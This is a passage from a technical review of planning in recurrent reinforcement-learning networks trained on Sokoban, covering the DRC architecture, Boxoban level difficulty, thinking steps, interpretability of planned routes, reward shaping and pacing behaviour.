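Many studies fill only one row. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their networks on the easiest Boxoban set and tested them on all three, which corresponds to A, B and C. They found that thinking steps help more on test levels with longer solutions, but this does not show whether training on longer solutions would have made the planning effect larger. Monti and colleagues also fill only one row, for models whose training they did not control.

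Saparov and colleagues come closest to the full grid. They trained networks of the same design on three kinds of graph, then tested every network on new graphs of all three kinds across the range of look-ahead. Any difference between the networks on the same test should therefore come from the training graphs or chance.

Chance can affect the results, because copies of a network that start from different random weights can perform very differently after training. Saparov and colleagues therefore trained 14 copies at each graph size in another experiment, and the share that learned the task at all fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Training on hard levels raises the same problem in reinforcement learning, because a network that rarely finishes a level gets little to learn from. If the network trained on hard levels does badly on every test, it may never have learned its training levels.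 Its score on new levels of the kind it trained on (E or I in the grid) would help to check this.

Graphs let an experimenter vary look-ahead (L) without changing the solution length, or the reverse. If the path to the goal is twelve steps long and its single rival is two, four or eight steps long, L is 2, 4 or 8 and the solution length stays at twelve. Keeping the rival at two steps and varying the path from four to forty steps changes the solution length but leaves L at 2.

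Saparov and colleagues produced graphs with a chosen look-ahead L by putting the goal at the end of a chain of L arrows, so required look-ahead and solution length usually increase together. In a graph of fixed size, increasing L also leaves room for fewer rival chains. The largest graphs in that experiment, with 41 vertices, have room for nine rival chains of full length when L is 4, but only one when L is 20.

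## Sokoban: training and testing at three levels of difficulty

The Boxoban levels come in three sets, which Guez and colleagues named unfiltered, medium and hard. They trained networks on both the unfiltered and the medium set, so theirs is one of the few Sokoban studies that varied the difficulty of the training levels as well as the test levels.

### The DRC network, step by step

Guez and colleagues gave the DRC an 80×80-pixel picture of the board at each move. Two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the picture, reduced it to a 10×10 map with 32 numbers for each square.

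The map then goes to a stack of memory modules of a type that researchers call ConvLSTM. Each module keeps two maps of its own, also with 32 numbers per square. One is the cell state c, which serves as long-term memory. The other is the output h, which the other modules can read. To update a square, a module reads the 3×3 patch around that square in the encoded board, in its own last output and in the output of the module below. From these it computes a candidate value g and three gates, f, i and o, each between 0 and 1. The new memory and output are

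c′ = f·c + i·tanh(g)

h′ = o·tanh(c′)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The gate f sets how much of the old memory survives, i sets how much of the candidate enters, and o sets how much the other modules can read. As an invented example, suppose c is 0.5, f is 0.9, i is 0.2 and tanh(g) is 1. The new memory is 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65. With f at 0.1 it would be 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, and most of the old content would be gone.

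Let F stand for one pass through the whole stack, x_t for the encoded board and s for all the maps the modules hold. With three passes per move, the state after move t is

s_t = F(F(F(s_{t−1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)

DRC(D, N) means a network with D modules in the stack and N passes per move, so the main network is DRC(3,3). The passes reuse the same weights, so extra passes add computation but no parameters. After the last pass, the network feeds the top module's output and the encoded board together through a layer of 256 units, which produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the return. The state s_t carries over to the next move, which is why thinking steps can change what the network does.

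Guez and colleagues added a few more connections, including one from the top module back to the bottom one and a pooled summary of each module's output that reaches every square at once. They found that none was critical. Without the pooled summary, for example, the network learned much more slowly at first but reached the same final score.

With 3×3 patches, each update carries information about a square only one square further, so the nine updates in a move carry it about nine squares. That is enough to cross the 8×8 playable area in a straight line, but not to follow a thirty-square route around walls. The pooled summary spreads information faster, but it does not record where anything is.

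On unfiltered levels, Guez and colleagues compared three ways of making nine updates per move. One module repeated nine times did worse than three modules repeated three times, DRC(3,3). Nine modules without repeats, DRC(9,1), learned more slowly at first but ended up performing about as well as DRC(3,3). The map-like memory mattered more than how the updates were arranged. After a billion moves of training, a network with ordinary LSTM modules, whose memory has no spatial layout, solved 74% of levels, against 99% for DRC(3,3).

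Networks with a built-in planning procedure also did worse. I2A, which learns a model of the game and simulates moves in it, solved 84%, and a value iteration network, whose layers imitate a standard planning algorithm, solved 56%. The value iteration network had only about 62,500 weights, so its low score may be due as much to its size as to its design.

### How the levels were sorted

The unfiltered levels come from a random generator, with 900,000 for training and 100,000 for testing. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) and reset its memory at every step, so that it had to process each position afresh. It solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept only those that this network failed to solve in ten attempts, 450,000 for training and 50,000 for testing.

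For the hard set, they trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved around 85%. They then took a separate collection of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that this stronger network failed to solve in ten attempts. The two training sets share only 119 levels, and no hard level appears in any other set.

Ten attempts make a strict filter. The network picks its moves at random according to the probabilities it computes, so it may fail a level once and solve it the next time. If it solves a level with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the level gets through the filter with probability

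(1 − p)¹⁰

A level that the network solves half the time has about a 0.1% chance of passing the filter, while one that it solves 2% of the time has an 82% chance. The medium set therefore consists mostly of levels that the filtering network almost never solved.

This also means that a network trained on the unfiltered set does meet difficult levels, though rarely. The filtering network failed about 5% of unfiltered levels on a single attempt, so at most about one generated level in twenty can have failed all ten attempts. Guez and colleagues must therefore have generated at least about ten million levels to get their 500,000 medium ones. Likewise, up to 45,000 of the 900,000 unfiltered training levels are medium.

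Medium levels are therefore those that a network with one memory module, one update per move and no memory of earlier moves fails to solve. Some of these levels probably need more computation than one update provides. Others may be hard only because the generator seldom produces such layouts, or because a usually reliable heuristic fails somewhere in the level.

Which levels count as "hard" also depends on how much training the filtering network had received. Guez and colleagues later found that a DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels solved 80% of the hard set in under 48 minutes of evaluation. A hand-written tree search that used a small DRC(1,1) to suggest moves solved 94%, but took ten hours. Explicit search can therefore solve more of the hard levels if given enough time, but a larger network solves most of them without it.

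### Training on medium levels

In a small part of the 2019 paper, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) directly on the medium training set and tested them on unseen medium levels. After a billion moves of training, DRC(3,3) solved 91.5% and DRC(9,1) solved 94%. For comparison, they showed the progress of a DRC(3,3) trained on unfiltered levels and tested on the same medium levels, but only as a curve.

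In a replication, *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained a DRC(3,3) on the unfiltered set for two billion moves. Most of the later studies examine this network, which has 1.29 million weights. It solved 70.4% of medium levels after one billion moves and 76.6% after two. Garriga-Alonso et al. also extracted the learning curves from the 2019 paper and found that their own were compatible with them, at least for DRC(3,3).

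| Network and training set | Unfiltered test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, unfiltered (Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2 billion moves) | 97.9% | 59.4% | 26.2% |
| DRC(3,3), unfiltered (Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2 billion moves) | 99.3% | 76.6% | 42.8% |
| DRC(3,3), medium (Guez and colleagues, 1 billion moves) | not reported | 91.5% | not reported |
| DRC(9,1), medium (Guez and colleagues, 1 billion moves) | not reported | 94% | 80% |

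The ResNet is a conventional image-processing network without memory. Training on medium levels adds about 21 percentage points to DRC(3,3)'s score on the medium test, comparing the two scores at one billion moves in the medium column. The estimate is rough because the scores come from two studies. Guez and colleagues used a penalty of 0.01 per move, while the replication used 0.1, and the two groups tested on different medium levels. The 80% on the hard test may also include levels that the network solved only after several attempts, which would inflate it relative to the one-attempt scores in the rows above.

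A gap of 21 points is still too large for such details to explain. Training on harder levels made the network better at harder levels. The gain could come from deeper look-ahead or from heuristics tuned to situations in medium levels. The network trained on medium levels practised on levels from the same source as its test, while the other spent at least 95% of its training on levels that a weak network could usually solve.

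The comparison between the two medium-trained networks is slight evidence for heuristics. DRC(9,1) and DRC(3,3) tied on unfiltered levels, but DRC(9,1) was 2.5 points ahead after medium training. Both perform nine updates per move, so DRC(9,1) had no extra time to look ahead. It did have more weights, about 2.2 million if each additional module adds about 149,000, by the replication's count. The extra weights may have let it store more rules, although the nine separate modules could also have learned a better way of planning.

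### Fewer levels and more boxes

Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels while keeping their difficulty the same. They trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 unfiltered levels and tested them on new ones. With 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3) scored 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, and DRC(1,1) scored 33.5 points lower. The larger network overfitted less, despite its extra capacity.

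In a billion moves of training, with at most 120 moves per episode, a network would see each of 10,000 levels at least 800 times, often enough to memorise them. The small gap for DRC(3,3) suggests that it learned something general instead. Guez and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained both networks to imitate an expert player. DRC(3,3) may have learned a planning procedure, but good heuristics also carry over to new levels.

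The networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. Guez and colleagues put this down to a lack of variety. A large set contains some very easy levels that a network can solve early in training, and these prepare it for harder ones, much as a planned curriculum would. A network trained on a small set may never solve some of its levels, so it cannot memorise their solutions.

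In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, search is advantageous once a task has enough different instances. The number of levels rises 900-fold across the three training sets, but the experiment does not test this prediction directly. Guez and colleagues measured only the share of levels solved in this experiment, not whether the networks trained on more levels benefited more from thinking steps.

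In another experiment, Guez and colleagues took networks trained on four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven, on a board of the same size. At seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points and stayed above 90%, while DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 points and fell below 80%. An earlier study had reported a loss of 34 points for I2A in the same test.

This is good evidence that the DRC had not simply memorised layouts. Its strength as evidence of look-ahead depends on whether the extra boxes got in each other's way, which nobody measured. The DRC also applies the same weights at every square, so it could use whatever it had learned to do with one box on a fifth or a seventh without further training.

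### Thinking steps during and after training

Guez and colleagues tested whether a trained DRC could use extra time by making it start each level with up to ten moves that had no effect. They ran five networks, all trained on unfiltered levels, on the same 5,000 medium levels. With the extra time, the DRCs solved about 5% more of them. A network with an ordinary LSTM memory gained nothing, so having a memory was not enough to benefit from the time.

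Garriga-Alonso and colleagues got almost the same result and broke it down by level. On 6.9% of medium levels, their network succeeded with six thinking steps after failing without them, and on 2.2% it failed after succeeding without them. The extra steps also led to a shorter solution on 19% of levels and a longer one on 5%. The result was the same on about half of all levels. Extra computation helps the network on some levels and hurts it on others, and the planning effect is the net gain.

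The planning effect appeared within the first 70 million moves of training. It later shrank on medium levels but not on hard ones, where the first version of the paper describes it as still growing at the end of training and the 2025 revision describes it as stable. Over the same period, the share of medium levels the network solved rose from 47.9% after 100 million moves to 76.6% after two billion. Most of that improvement came after the planning effect had levelled off, so better use of extra time cannot explain it.

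Garriga-Alonso and colleagues conclude that the training rewards the planning effect on harder levels and discourages it on easier ones, perhaps because the network learns to gain time by pacing around. A simpler explanation may be that as the network learns to solve more medium levels without thinking steps, fewer remain for those steps to help with. At the end of training, it failed 23% of medium levels without thinking steps, against 57% of hard ones. Whichever explanation is right, the medium and hard results come from the same training and differ only in the levels used for testing.

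### Longer routes

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues grouped the 50,000 medium validation levels by the fewest thinking steps the network needed to solve them. Groups that needed more steps had longer solutions on average, but the number of positions A* had to examine rose only weakly and unevenly.

The link with A* may be weak because the network uses different heuristics, but the architecture offers another explanation. A solver that examines positions one by one takes longer when there are more alternatives. The DRC updates all squares at once, so extra alternatives add little time, while a longer route takes longer because information has to travel further. A parallel search would therefore produce the observed pattern, so the weak link with A* is not much evidence against search. A procedure that simply draws routes would produce the same pattern.

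A DRC(1,1), which does a single update per move, also benefited from thinking steps. But the levels it solved with more steps did not have longer solutions than those it solved with fewer. Unlike DRC(3,3), this network could not use the extra time to make longer plans.

The zig-zag levels have much longer routes. The player has to push boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right, up and down through a series of vertical lanes, and the experimenters can add lanes without changing anything else. With its final stage replaced so that it could play on larger boards, the network solved every zig-zag level up to 15×15, which has five lanes, and failed from 16×16 onwards. On those larger boards, it pushed the boxes through only some of the lanes.

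The sharp limit could mean that the network never learned a general method, or that its method breaks down over long distances. A later experiment favours the second explanation. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues identified the weights that extend a planned route from one square to the next and multiplied them by 1.4. The network then solved a 40×40 level without further training, apparently because its routes no longer faded before they reached their ends. This is only one level, and the edit required knowing which weights to change, but a collection of heuristics fitted to 10×10 boards would probably not have responded this way.

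Levels made by people are a less controlled test, because size, layout and the number of boxes all change together. On a collection of small levels made for children, with at most five boxes, the network solved 87%, and 93% with two thinking steps. It solved none of the levels in several of the harder collections. In most collections, two to four thinking steps helped a little and adding more did not help. One level, however, required 128 thinking steps, or 1,152 further updates. The network solved another level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

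One failure is revealing because the level is small. The network endlessly tries to push two boxes onto the same target. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem in which a planner that handles its goals one at a time lets them interfere with each other. The network may plan good routes for the separate boxes, but here it fails to combine them.

### Evidence from inside the networks

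Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels for 250 million moves. They then tested whether it represents, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Simple probes trained on the memory at each square did far better than probes given only the board. Giving the memory probes the surrounding 3×3 patch added almost nothing, so the network stores its plan for a square in the memory at that square.

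Together, the readings for all squares form a set of arrows that usually connects boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these arrows develop over the first moves of a level. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and sometimes changed course after running into an obstacle. They say this closely resembles a parallel bidirectional search. When they held the network still for five moves, giving it 15 more passes, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what it would later do.

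To test whether the network acts on these arrows, they built levels with a short route and a long one and edited the network's memory to favour the long one. The edit made the player take the longer route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the module, and made a box take it in 56% to 81%. Edits of similar size in random directions worked in about 30% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for the box.

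Bush and colleagues also saved the network after every million moves for the first 50 million to see when this ability arises. The versions whose memory held a more readable plan also gained more from five thinking steps on medium levels. This is moderate evidence that the plans produce the planning effect, weaker than the evidence from the edits, because two abilities that both improve with practice will correlate even if neither depends on the other.

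None of this settles whether the network searches. In their 2025 revision, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that it does not search explicitly. They had trained probes to read the expected return from the activations at each square, hoping to find separate values for competing plans, but found none. A probe that used the whole board predicted the network's estimate of the return almost perfectly, but they thought this probe was probably just counting the squares the player would visit.

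Taufeeque and colleagues then studied the weights of the same network. Each of its three modules has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number at every square. Of the 96 channels, 59 record planned routes. When the researchers wiped the memory of these 59 at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

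Routes start at boxes, targets and the player. Some weights extend a route straight ahead and weaker ones turn it, so the network tends to turn a route only when the way forward is blocked. The network puts negative values into the route channels at walls and other obstacles. The weights that extend routes also carry these values back along a route that leads nowhere, erasing it and leaving room for an alternative. When two routes leave the same box in different directions, they suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

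In one level with two equally good routes from a box to its target, the network represented both before its first move, and the down-then-right route became dominant within a few updates. In a similar level, both routes stayed active when the researchers removed the weights through which the directions suppress each other. The network can therefore represent competing plans and choose between them, which the earlier probes had not detected. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

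This is only partly search. The network generates routes and chooses between them, but its evaluation is crude. A route loses strength if it hits an obstacle, and short routes tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner, not because the network compares their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two paths. The studies show competition between routes for one box but not between whole solutions, where moving the boxes in the wrong order can cause deadlock.

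Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless regard the network as a mesa-optimizer, and say that it settles whether such systems exist. They argue that it has its own objective because the strengths of its routes do not reflect the 0.1 penalty for each move in training. In the slides for a later talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are a little more cautious and credit the network with "sort of a value function". The case for calling it a mesa-optimizer depends on accepting route strength as a measure of value, which is reasonable for a single route but a weak basis for claims about the goals of the whole network.

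### Whether difficult training produced the look-ahead

The networks whose plans researchers have read, edited and traced were all trained on unfiltered levels, as were the networks in which Guez and colleagues measured the gain from thinking steps. The easiest Boxoban set was therefore enough for networks to learn some form of look-ahead. This may be because the set includes a small share of difficult levels, or because a network that cannot see a few moves ahead already does badly on ordinary levels, which have four boxes and irreversible pushes. Separating these explanations would require training a DRC on the unfiltered set with every difficult level removed.

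In the 2019 comparison by Guez and colleagues, training on harder levels raised scores on harder levels by a wide margin. The comparison does not show whether this also produced more look-ahead, because they did not report thinking steps or any internal measurements for the medium-trained networks. The medium levels were selected using a network, so they differ from the unfiltered levels in every respect that affects that network's performance. Even a larger planning effect would therefore not show that required look-ahead was the cause. Bush and colleagues leave the role of training factors, such as the dynamics of the environment, to future work.

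One result from the replication would make such a comparison more informative. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues plotted the scores of many training checkpoints of their networks on the unfiltered set against their scores on the harder sets. The ResNet and the DRC(3,3) fell on the same curve, so a ResNet that matched a DRC on easy levels also matched it on hard ones, even though it has no memory and cannot benefit from thinking steps. If medium-trained networks also fell on that curve, harder training would look like a faster way to the same general skill. If they lay above it, harder training would have taught them something that easy levels do not, and thinking steps and probes could help to find out what. The 450,000 medium training levels are already public, so most of the remaining work would be training the networks.

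## Delayed reward and the cost of taking time

In the Sokoban experiments, the reward stayed the same while the levels changed. Guez and colleagues used the scheme described earlier from the paper that introduced I2A, which gives 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off. Their penalty for each move was 0.01 and that of Taufeeque and colleagues was 0.1, but both used a discount factor of 0.97. These numbers determine how much a distant success is worth compared with an immediate point, and how much return a network loses when it makes moves only to gain time for computation.

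### What a distant reward is worth

A reward k moves away is worth 0.97^k of its undiscounted value. The table compares the discounted finishing reward with the discounted penalty for the moves needed to reach it.

| Moves until the finish | Value of the +10 | Cost of the moves at 0.1 each | Cost of the moves at 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.4 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
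| 100 | 0.48 | 3.2 | 0.32 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per move, the total discounted penalty exceeds the discounted reward for finishing once the finish is about 46 moves away. Finishing is still better than failing, because an attempt that reaches the 120-move limit without placing a box loses about 3.2 points. But the gap between success and failure shrinks from about 5.3 points when the finish is 30 moves away to about half a point at 100, so training has a much weaker signal for adjusting the opening moves of a long level.

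Guez and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.97 for practical reasons. They report that a smaller value, together with a related setting, slightly lowered the best performance but made training steadier and improved the average across runs.

Discounting also puts a price on time. Suppose a network can solve a level in 30 moves, placing its boxes at moves 9, 16, 23 and 30, for a return of V. If it wastes one move first, its return becomes −c + γV, where c is the cost of a move, so the wasted move costs

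c + (1 − γ)V

With a per-move penalty c of 0.1, V is about 4.5 and the wasted move reduces the return by 0.23. With c at 0.01, V is about 6.3 and the reduction is 0.20. The penalty differs tenfold between the two studies, but the total loss from a wasted move differs by less than a fifth, and most of that loss comes from discounting.

### Shaping a reward without changing the best policy

Adding rewards for progress towards a goal is called reward shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) list early uses of it, including a robot that learned to press keys on a keyboard and a group of mobile robots that learned to forage. Badly chosen rewards can teach the learner to make progress repeatedly without reaching the goal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. If the designer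 adds 3 points for each move towards the goal and no extra penalty for moving back, a move forward earns 2 points overall and a move back loses 1. The bicycle then earns more by going back and forth for ever than by reaching the goal. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

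Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever the potential, every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse.

The proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. In a puzzle where every move has a certain result, Q satisfies

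Q(s, a) = R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the ordinary reward and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)]

This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change. Riding the bicycle back and forth gains no extra reward, because the return move cancels the shaping reward from the outward move.

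Attempts that end need extra care. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that over an attempt of N moves the shaping rewards add up to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The starting potential Φ(s_0) is the same whatever the network does, but the final potential depends on where the attempt ends. In his example, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the state with no reward becomes the better choice whenever γ is above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, including where it ends only because time has run out, fixes this.

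### How far the box bonus departs from that form

Let b(s) be the number of boxes on targets. The Sokoban bonus for a move is b(s′) − b(s), while the shaping formula with b as the potential gives γb(s′) − b(s). The difference is (1 − γ)b(s′), or 0.03 per move for every box on a target. Adding up the bonuses over a whole attempt of N moves gives

−b(s_0) + γ^N b(s_N) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(j−1) b(s_j)

where the sum runs over moves j = 1 to N. Only −b(s_0) would remain if the bonus had the form that preserves the best policy. The term with b(s_N) pays for the boxes on targets at the end, and the sum pays for having had them there earlier. In the 30-move solution above, the bonuses are worth 2.34, of which 1.60 comes from the final state and 0.74 from the timing.

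The reward for the final state is mostly harmless, because a solved level always ends with four boxes on targets, so this reward acts like a larger reward for finishing. A failed attempt that leaves three boxes on targets also earns some of this reward, but after 120 moves it is worth only about 0.08.

The timing bonus rewards placing boxes early. Placing the first box at move 5 instead of move 20 adds about 0.32 to the return of a 30-move solution. If c is 0.1, each extra move before the last push lowers the return by about 0.18, so the best policy would lengthen the solution by one move to place the first box early, but not by two. Without the bonus, the shortest solution would always be best.

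The same incentive can also favour ruining a level. In the earlier two-box position, the greedy push ruins the level but was the better choice with γ at 0.5. At 0.97, it becomes the better choice only if the lower passage is long enough for the solution to take about 95 moves. Few levels need nearly that many moves, and the median is 30. Taufeeque and colleagues also ended training attempts at a random point between 91 and 120 moves, so a network could not always have finished such a level.

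The bonus therefore changes the best policy only a little, which makes it a poor explanation for the premature pushes by trained networks. When the Sokoban network placed its first box about four moves too early, six thinking steps were enough to correct the mistake. The reward was the same with and without those steps, so the network was probably failing to find the better line of play. The bonus may still have encouraged the habit early in training, when a network can place a box but can't yet finish a level. Neither group reports training a network without the bonus, which would test this directly.

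### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their trained network sometimes walks in a cycle, returning to the square where it started without having touched a box, even though each wasted move lowers its reward by about 0.2. They call this pacing, and suggest that training encourages it because it gives the network more rounds of computation before a move it cannot undo.

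They recorded 13,702 cycles on the medium validation levels, most of which began in the first five moves. They compared steps inside cycles with steps at the same point in other attempts, using the hard levels and the probe that reads future box movements:

| | During cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plan at the start (F1) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per move, in percentage points | 0.96 | 0.60 |
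| Growth of the plan per move, in squares | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The network paces when its plan is poor, and the plan improves about 60% faster while it does. Part of this difference may arise because a poor plan has more room to improve. The researchers matched steps by their position in the attempt, not by the quality of the plan. The two distributions also overlap, and the researchers accept that some cycles may be accidental.

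The interventions give stronger evidence. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five moves. Another test replaced a cycle of N moves with N thinking steps just as the network was about to begin it. In at least 60% of the levels, the network then made the same moves as it had originally made after the cycle, for at least 30 steps. This suggests that the walking itself served no purpose. The smaller DRC(1,1) also paces, but thinking steps removed only 60% of its early cycles, so more of them may be accidental.

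A rough calculation shows when pacing is worthwhile. It uses the 30-move level again, with c at 0.1, and assumes that in a failed attempt the network places the first three boxes on schedule and then wanders until move 120. If the network would solve the level half the time without pacing, six wasted moves are worthwhile only if they raise its chance of success to about 67%. If it would already solve the level more than about 77% of the time, they are not worthwhile even if they guarantee success. With c at 0.01, the first threshold barely changes, to 68%, because a smaller move penalty reduces the loss from failure as well as the loss from pacing.

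By this estimate, pacing on every medium level would lose more reward than it gained, because the network solved 76.6% of them without thinking steps and the planning effect added only 4.7 percentage points. Pacing raises the overall return only if the network does it mainly on levels where its plan is poor, and the lower accuracy at the start of cycles suggests that it does. The training reward can therefore favour a slow start on those levels, even though each wasted move by itself lowers the return.

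### Making it cheaper to wait

The standard network cannot stand still, so it can gain time only by walking. Taufeeque and colleagues retrained DRC(3,3) networks for 800 million moves with an added no-op, an action that does nothing. The penalty for moving was always 0.1, and the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, with three training runs at each value. If the network paces to gain time, it should switch to no-ops when their penalty is smaller than the penalty for moving.

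As expected, the networks used more no-ops when the penalty for them was smaller, while the total number of steps spent in cycles, counting no-ops, stayed about constant or fell slightly. The count excluded steps after the last box was placed, because a network that has made a level unsolvable tends to walk in circles until time runs out, and those steps would have swamped the result. Because the experiment varied the reward during training, it is better evidence about what training encourages than observations of a finished network. The networks still walked in some cycles, which the researchers attribute to accident.

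It is less obvious why the networks did not wait more when the no-op penalty was smaller. One reason may be that the total loss from waiting, including discounting, did not fall much. In the 30-move example, halving the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the total loss per wasted move from 0.23 to 0.18, about a fifth. The networks may also have needed a fairly fixed amount of time, after which further computation added little.

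The share of medium levels solved fell from 70% to 60% over the range of penalties. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as similar performance, but ten percentage points is about twice the planning effect. They don't explain the drop. Small penalties for no-ops may have made early learning harder. A network that cannot yet solve anything loses about 3.2 points of return by moving until the time limit, but only 1.6 by standing still if the no-op penalty is 0.05. It can then easily improve its return by standing still, without learning anything about boxes.

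### Two effects of sparse reward

Removing the box bonus would make the reward sparse, which would both help and hinder learning to look ahead. A network would lose the incentive to make greedy moves, because an early push would earn nothing, but it would also get no positive feedback until it first finished a level.

| Reward for boxes, besides +10 for finishing | Effect on the best policy | Feedback early in training |
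|---|---|---|
| None | None | Only move costs until the first solved level |
| +1 and −1, with γ at 0.97 | Slightly favours early placement | A signal whenever a box reaches or leaves a target |
| γb(s′) − b(s), with zero potential at the end | None | Almost the same signal, until the last move takes it back |
| Shaping with the best achievable return as the potential | None | Every mistake costs something at once |

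Klassen notes that the potential in the last row would make learning easy, because every best move would earn exactly zero and every other move would earn less. Knowing this potential for a new puzzle amounts to having solved it, but the example shows that reward delay and required look-ahead are separate. The feedback would be immediate, yet the network would still have to work out the best move before making it, much as in supervised next-step training. The number of boxes on targets is a poor substitute because a greedy push can raise it while making the level unsolvable. Even in the form that preserves the best policy, it would give a novice network misleading feedback.

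Networks can sometimes learn from a sparse reward. Guez and colleagues also trained networks to cross a 32×32 grid with obstacles, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting an obstacle, which ended the attempt, and −0.01 for any other move. DRC(3,3) solved 30% of the grids after a million moves of training and 99% after ten million. A conventional network without memory went from 3% to 90%. The start and goal positions were random, so some goals were close enough for an untrained network to reach by chance. Curricula, covered in a later section, provide such easy successes deliberately.

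Sparse reward also slows learning because credit for a distant success reaches early moves only indirectly. In both Sokoban studies, training processed play in segments of 20 moves, so a finish 30 moves away could influence the opening only through the network's own estimates of its return. Within a segment, learning depended on surprises, meaning gaps between an estimate and what followed. Both programs gave a surprise k moves ahead a weight of (γλ)^k, where λ is a second setting below 1. Guez and colleagues set λ to 0.97, so a surprise ten moves ahead kept 54% of its weight. Taufeeque and colleagues set it to 0.5, which leaves less than 0.1%, so nearly all credit for a distant success had to travel back through their network's estimates, a few moves at a time. Their DRC(3,3) still learned about as well as the 2019 network. The comparison is not controlled, because the penalty per move and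 other settings also differed, but it suggests that 30-move levels with box bonuses are short enough for the estimates to pass credit back to the early moves.

### Experiments on delay and reward

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, studied much longer distances using an artificial combination lock, a row of H states with two actions in each. One action, chosen at random when the lock is built, moves the player forward, and the other sends it back to the beginning. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the player reaches the end, and rewards are not discounted. The networks learned from recorded play instead of their own attempts.

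The researchers compared two ways of learning the value of each action. In the one-step method, the training target for a state is the next reward plus the network's own estimate for the following state. Any error in that estimate passes into the target, and errors can build up along the row. In the 64-step method, the target adds up 64 rewards before using an estimate, so learning a lock of 4,096 states involves a chain of 64 estimates instead of 4,096. The correct values are the same for both methods.

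Park and colleagues trained and tested networks on locks with between 256 and 4,096 states. As the lock grew, performance fell faster with one-step targets than with longer ones, and the one-step value estimates had larger errors. Using longer targets therefore reduced the harm done by delay without changing the task or the best policy. Shortening the horizon also helped in their simulated robot tasks, including Lights Out and box-moving, which a later section covers.

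But the lock requires almost no look-ahead. A wrong action sends the player back at once, and the correct actions are random, so a network can only memorise them. The experiment shows that a long horizon can make values hard to learn even when each decision is trivial. It can't show whether a network that learned the values more accurately would also plan further ahead.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, changed the reward more directly. Intrinsic motivation is an extra reward that the training program generates itself, for example when a network reaches an unfamiliar state. Such rewards help where the ordinary reward is sparse, but they can also change which policy is best. Forbes and colleagues converted them into a potential-based form and tested them in two small grid environments: DoorKey, where the player needs a key to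 get through a door, and Cliff Walking. The conversion stopped the network from settling on an inferior policy and could also speed up training. One would expect this benefit from the 1999 theorem. The experiments measured the quality and speed of learning, not how the trained networks chose their moves.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) deals with delayed reward in a program that designs training levels for another network, the player. Such a program usually has to build a whole grid before it learns how useful the grid was. In this paper, the program builds each part only when the player is about to see it, so its reward can be tied to the parts that produced it. This worked better than earlier methods, especially on larger grids. The method made only the level designer's reward denser and left the player's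 unchanged.

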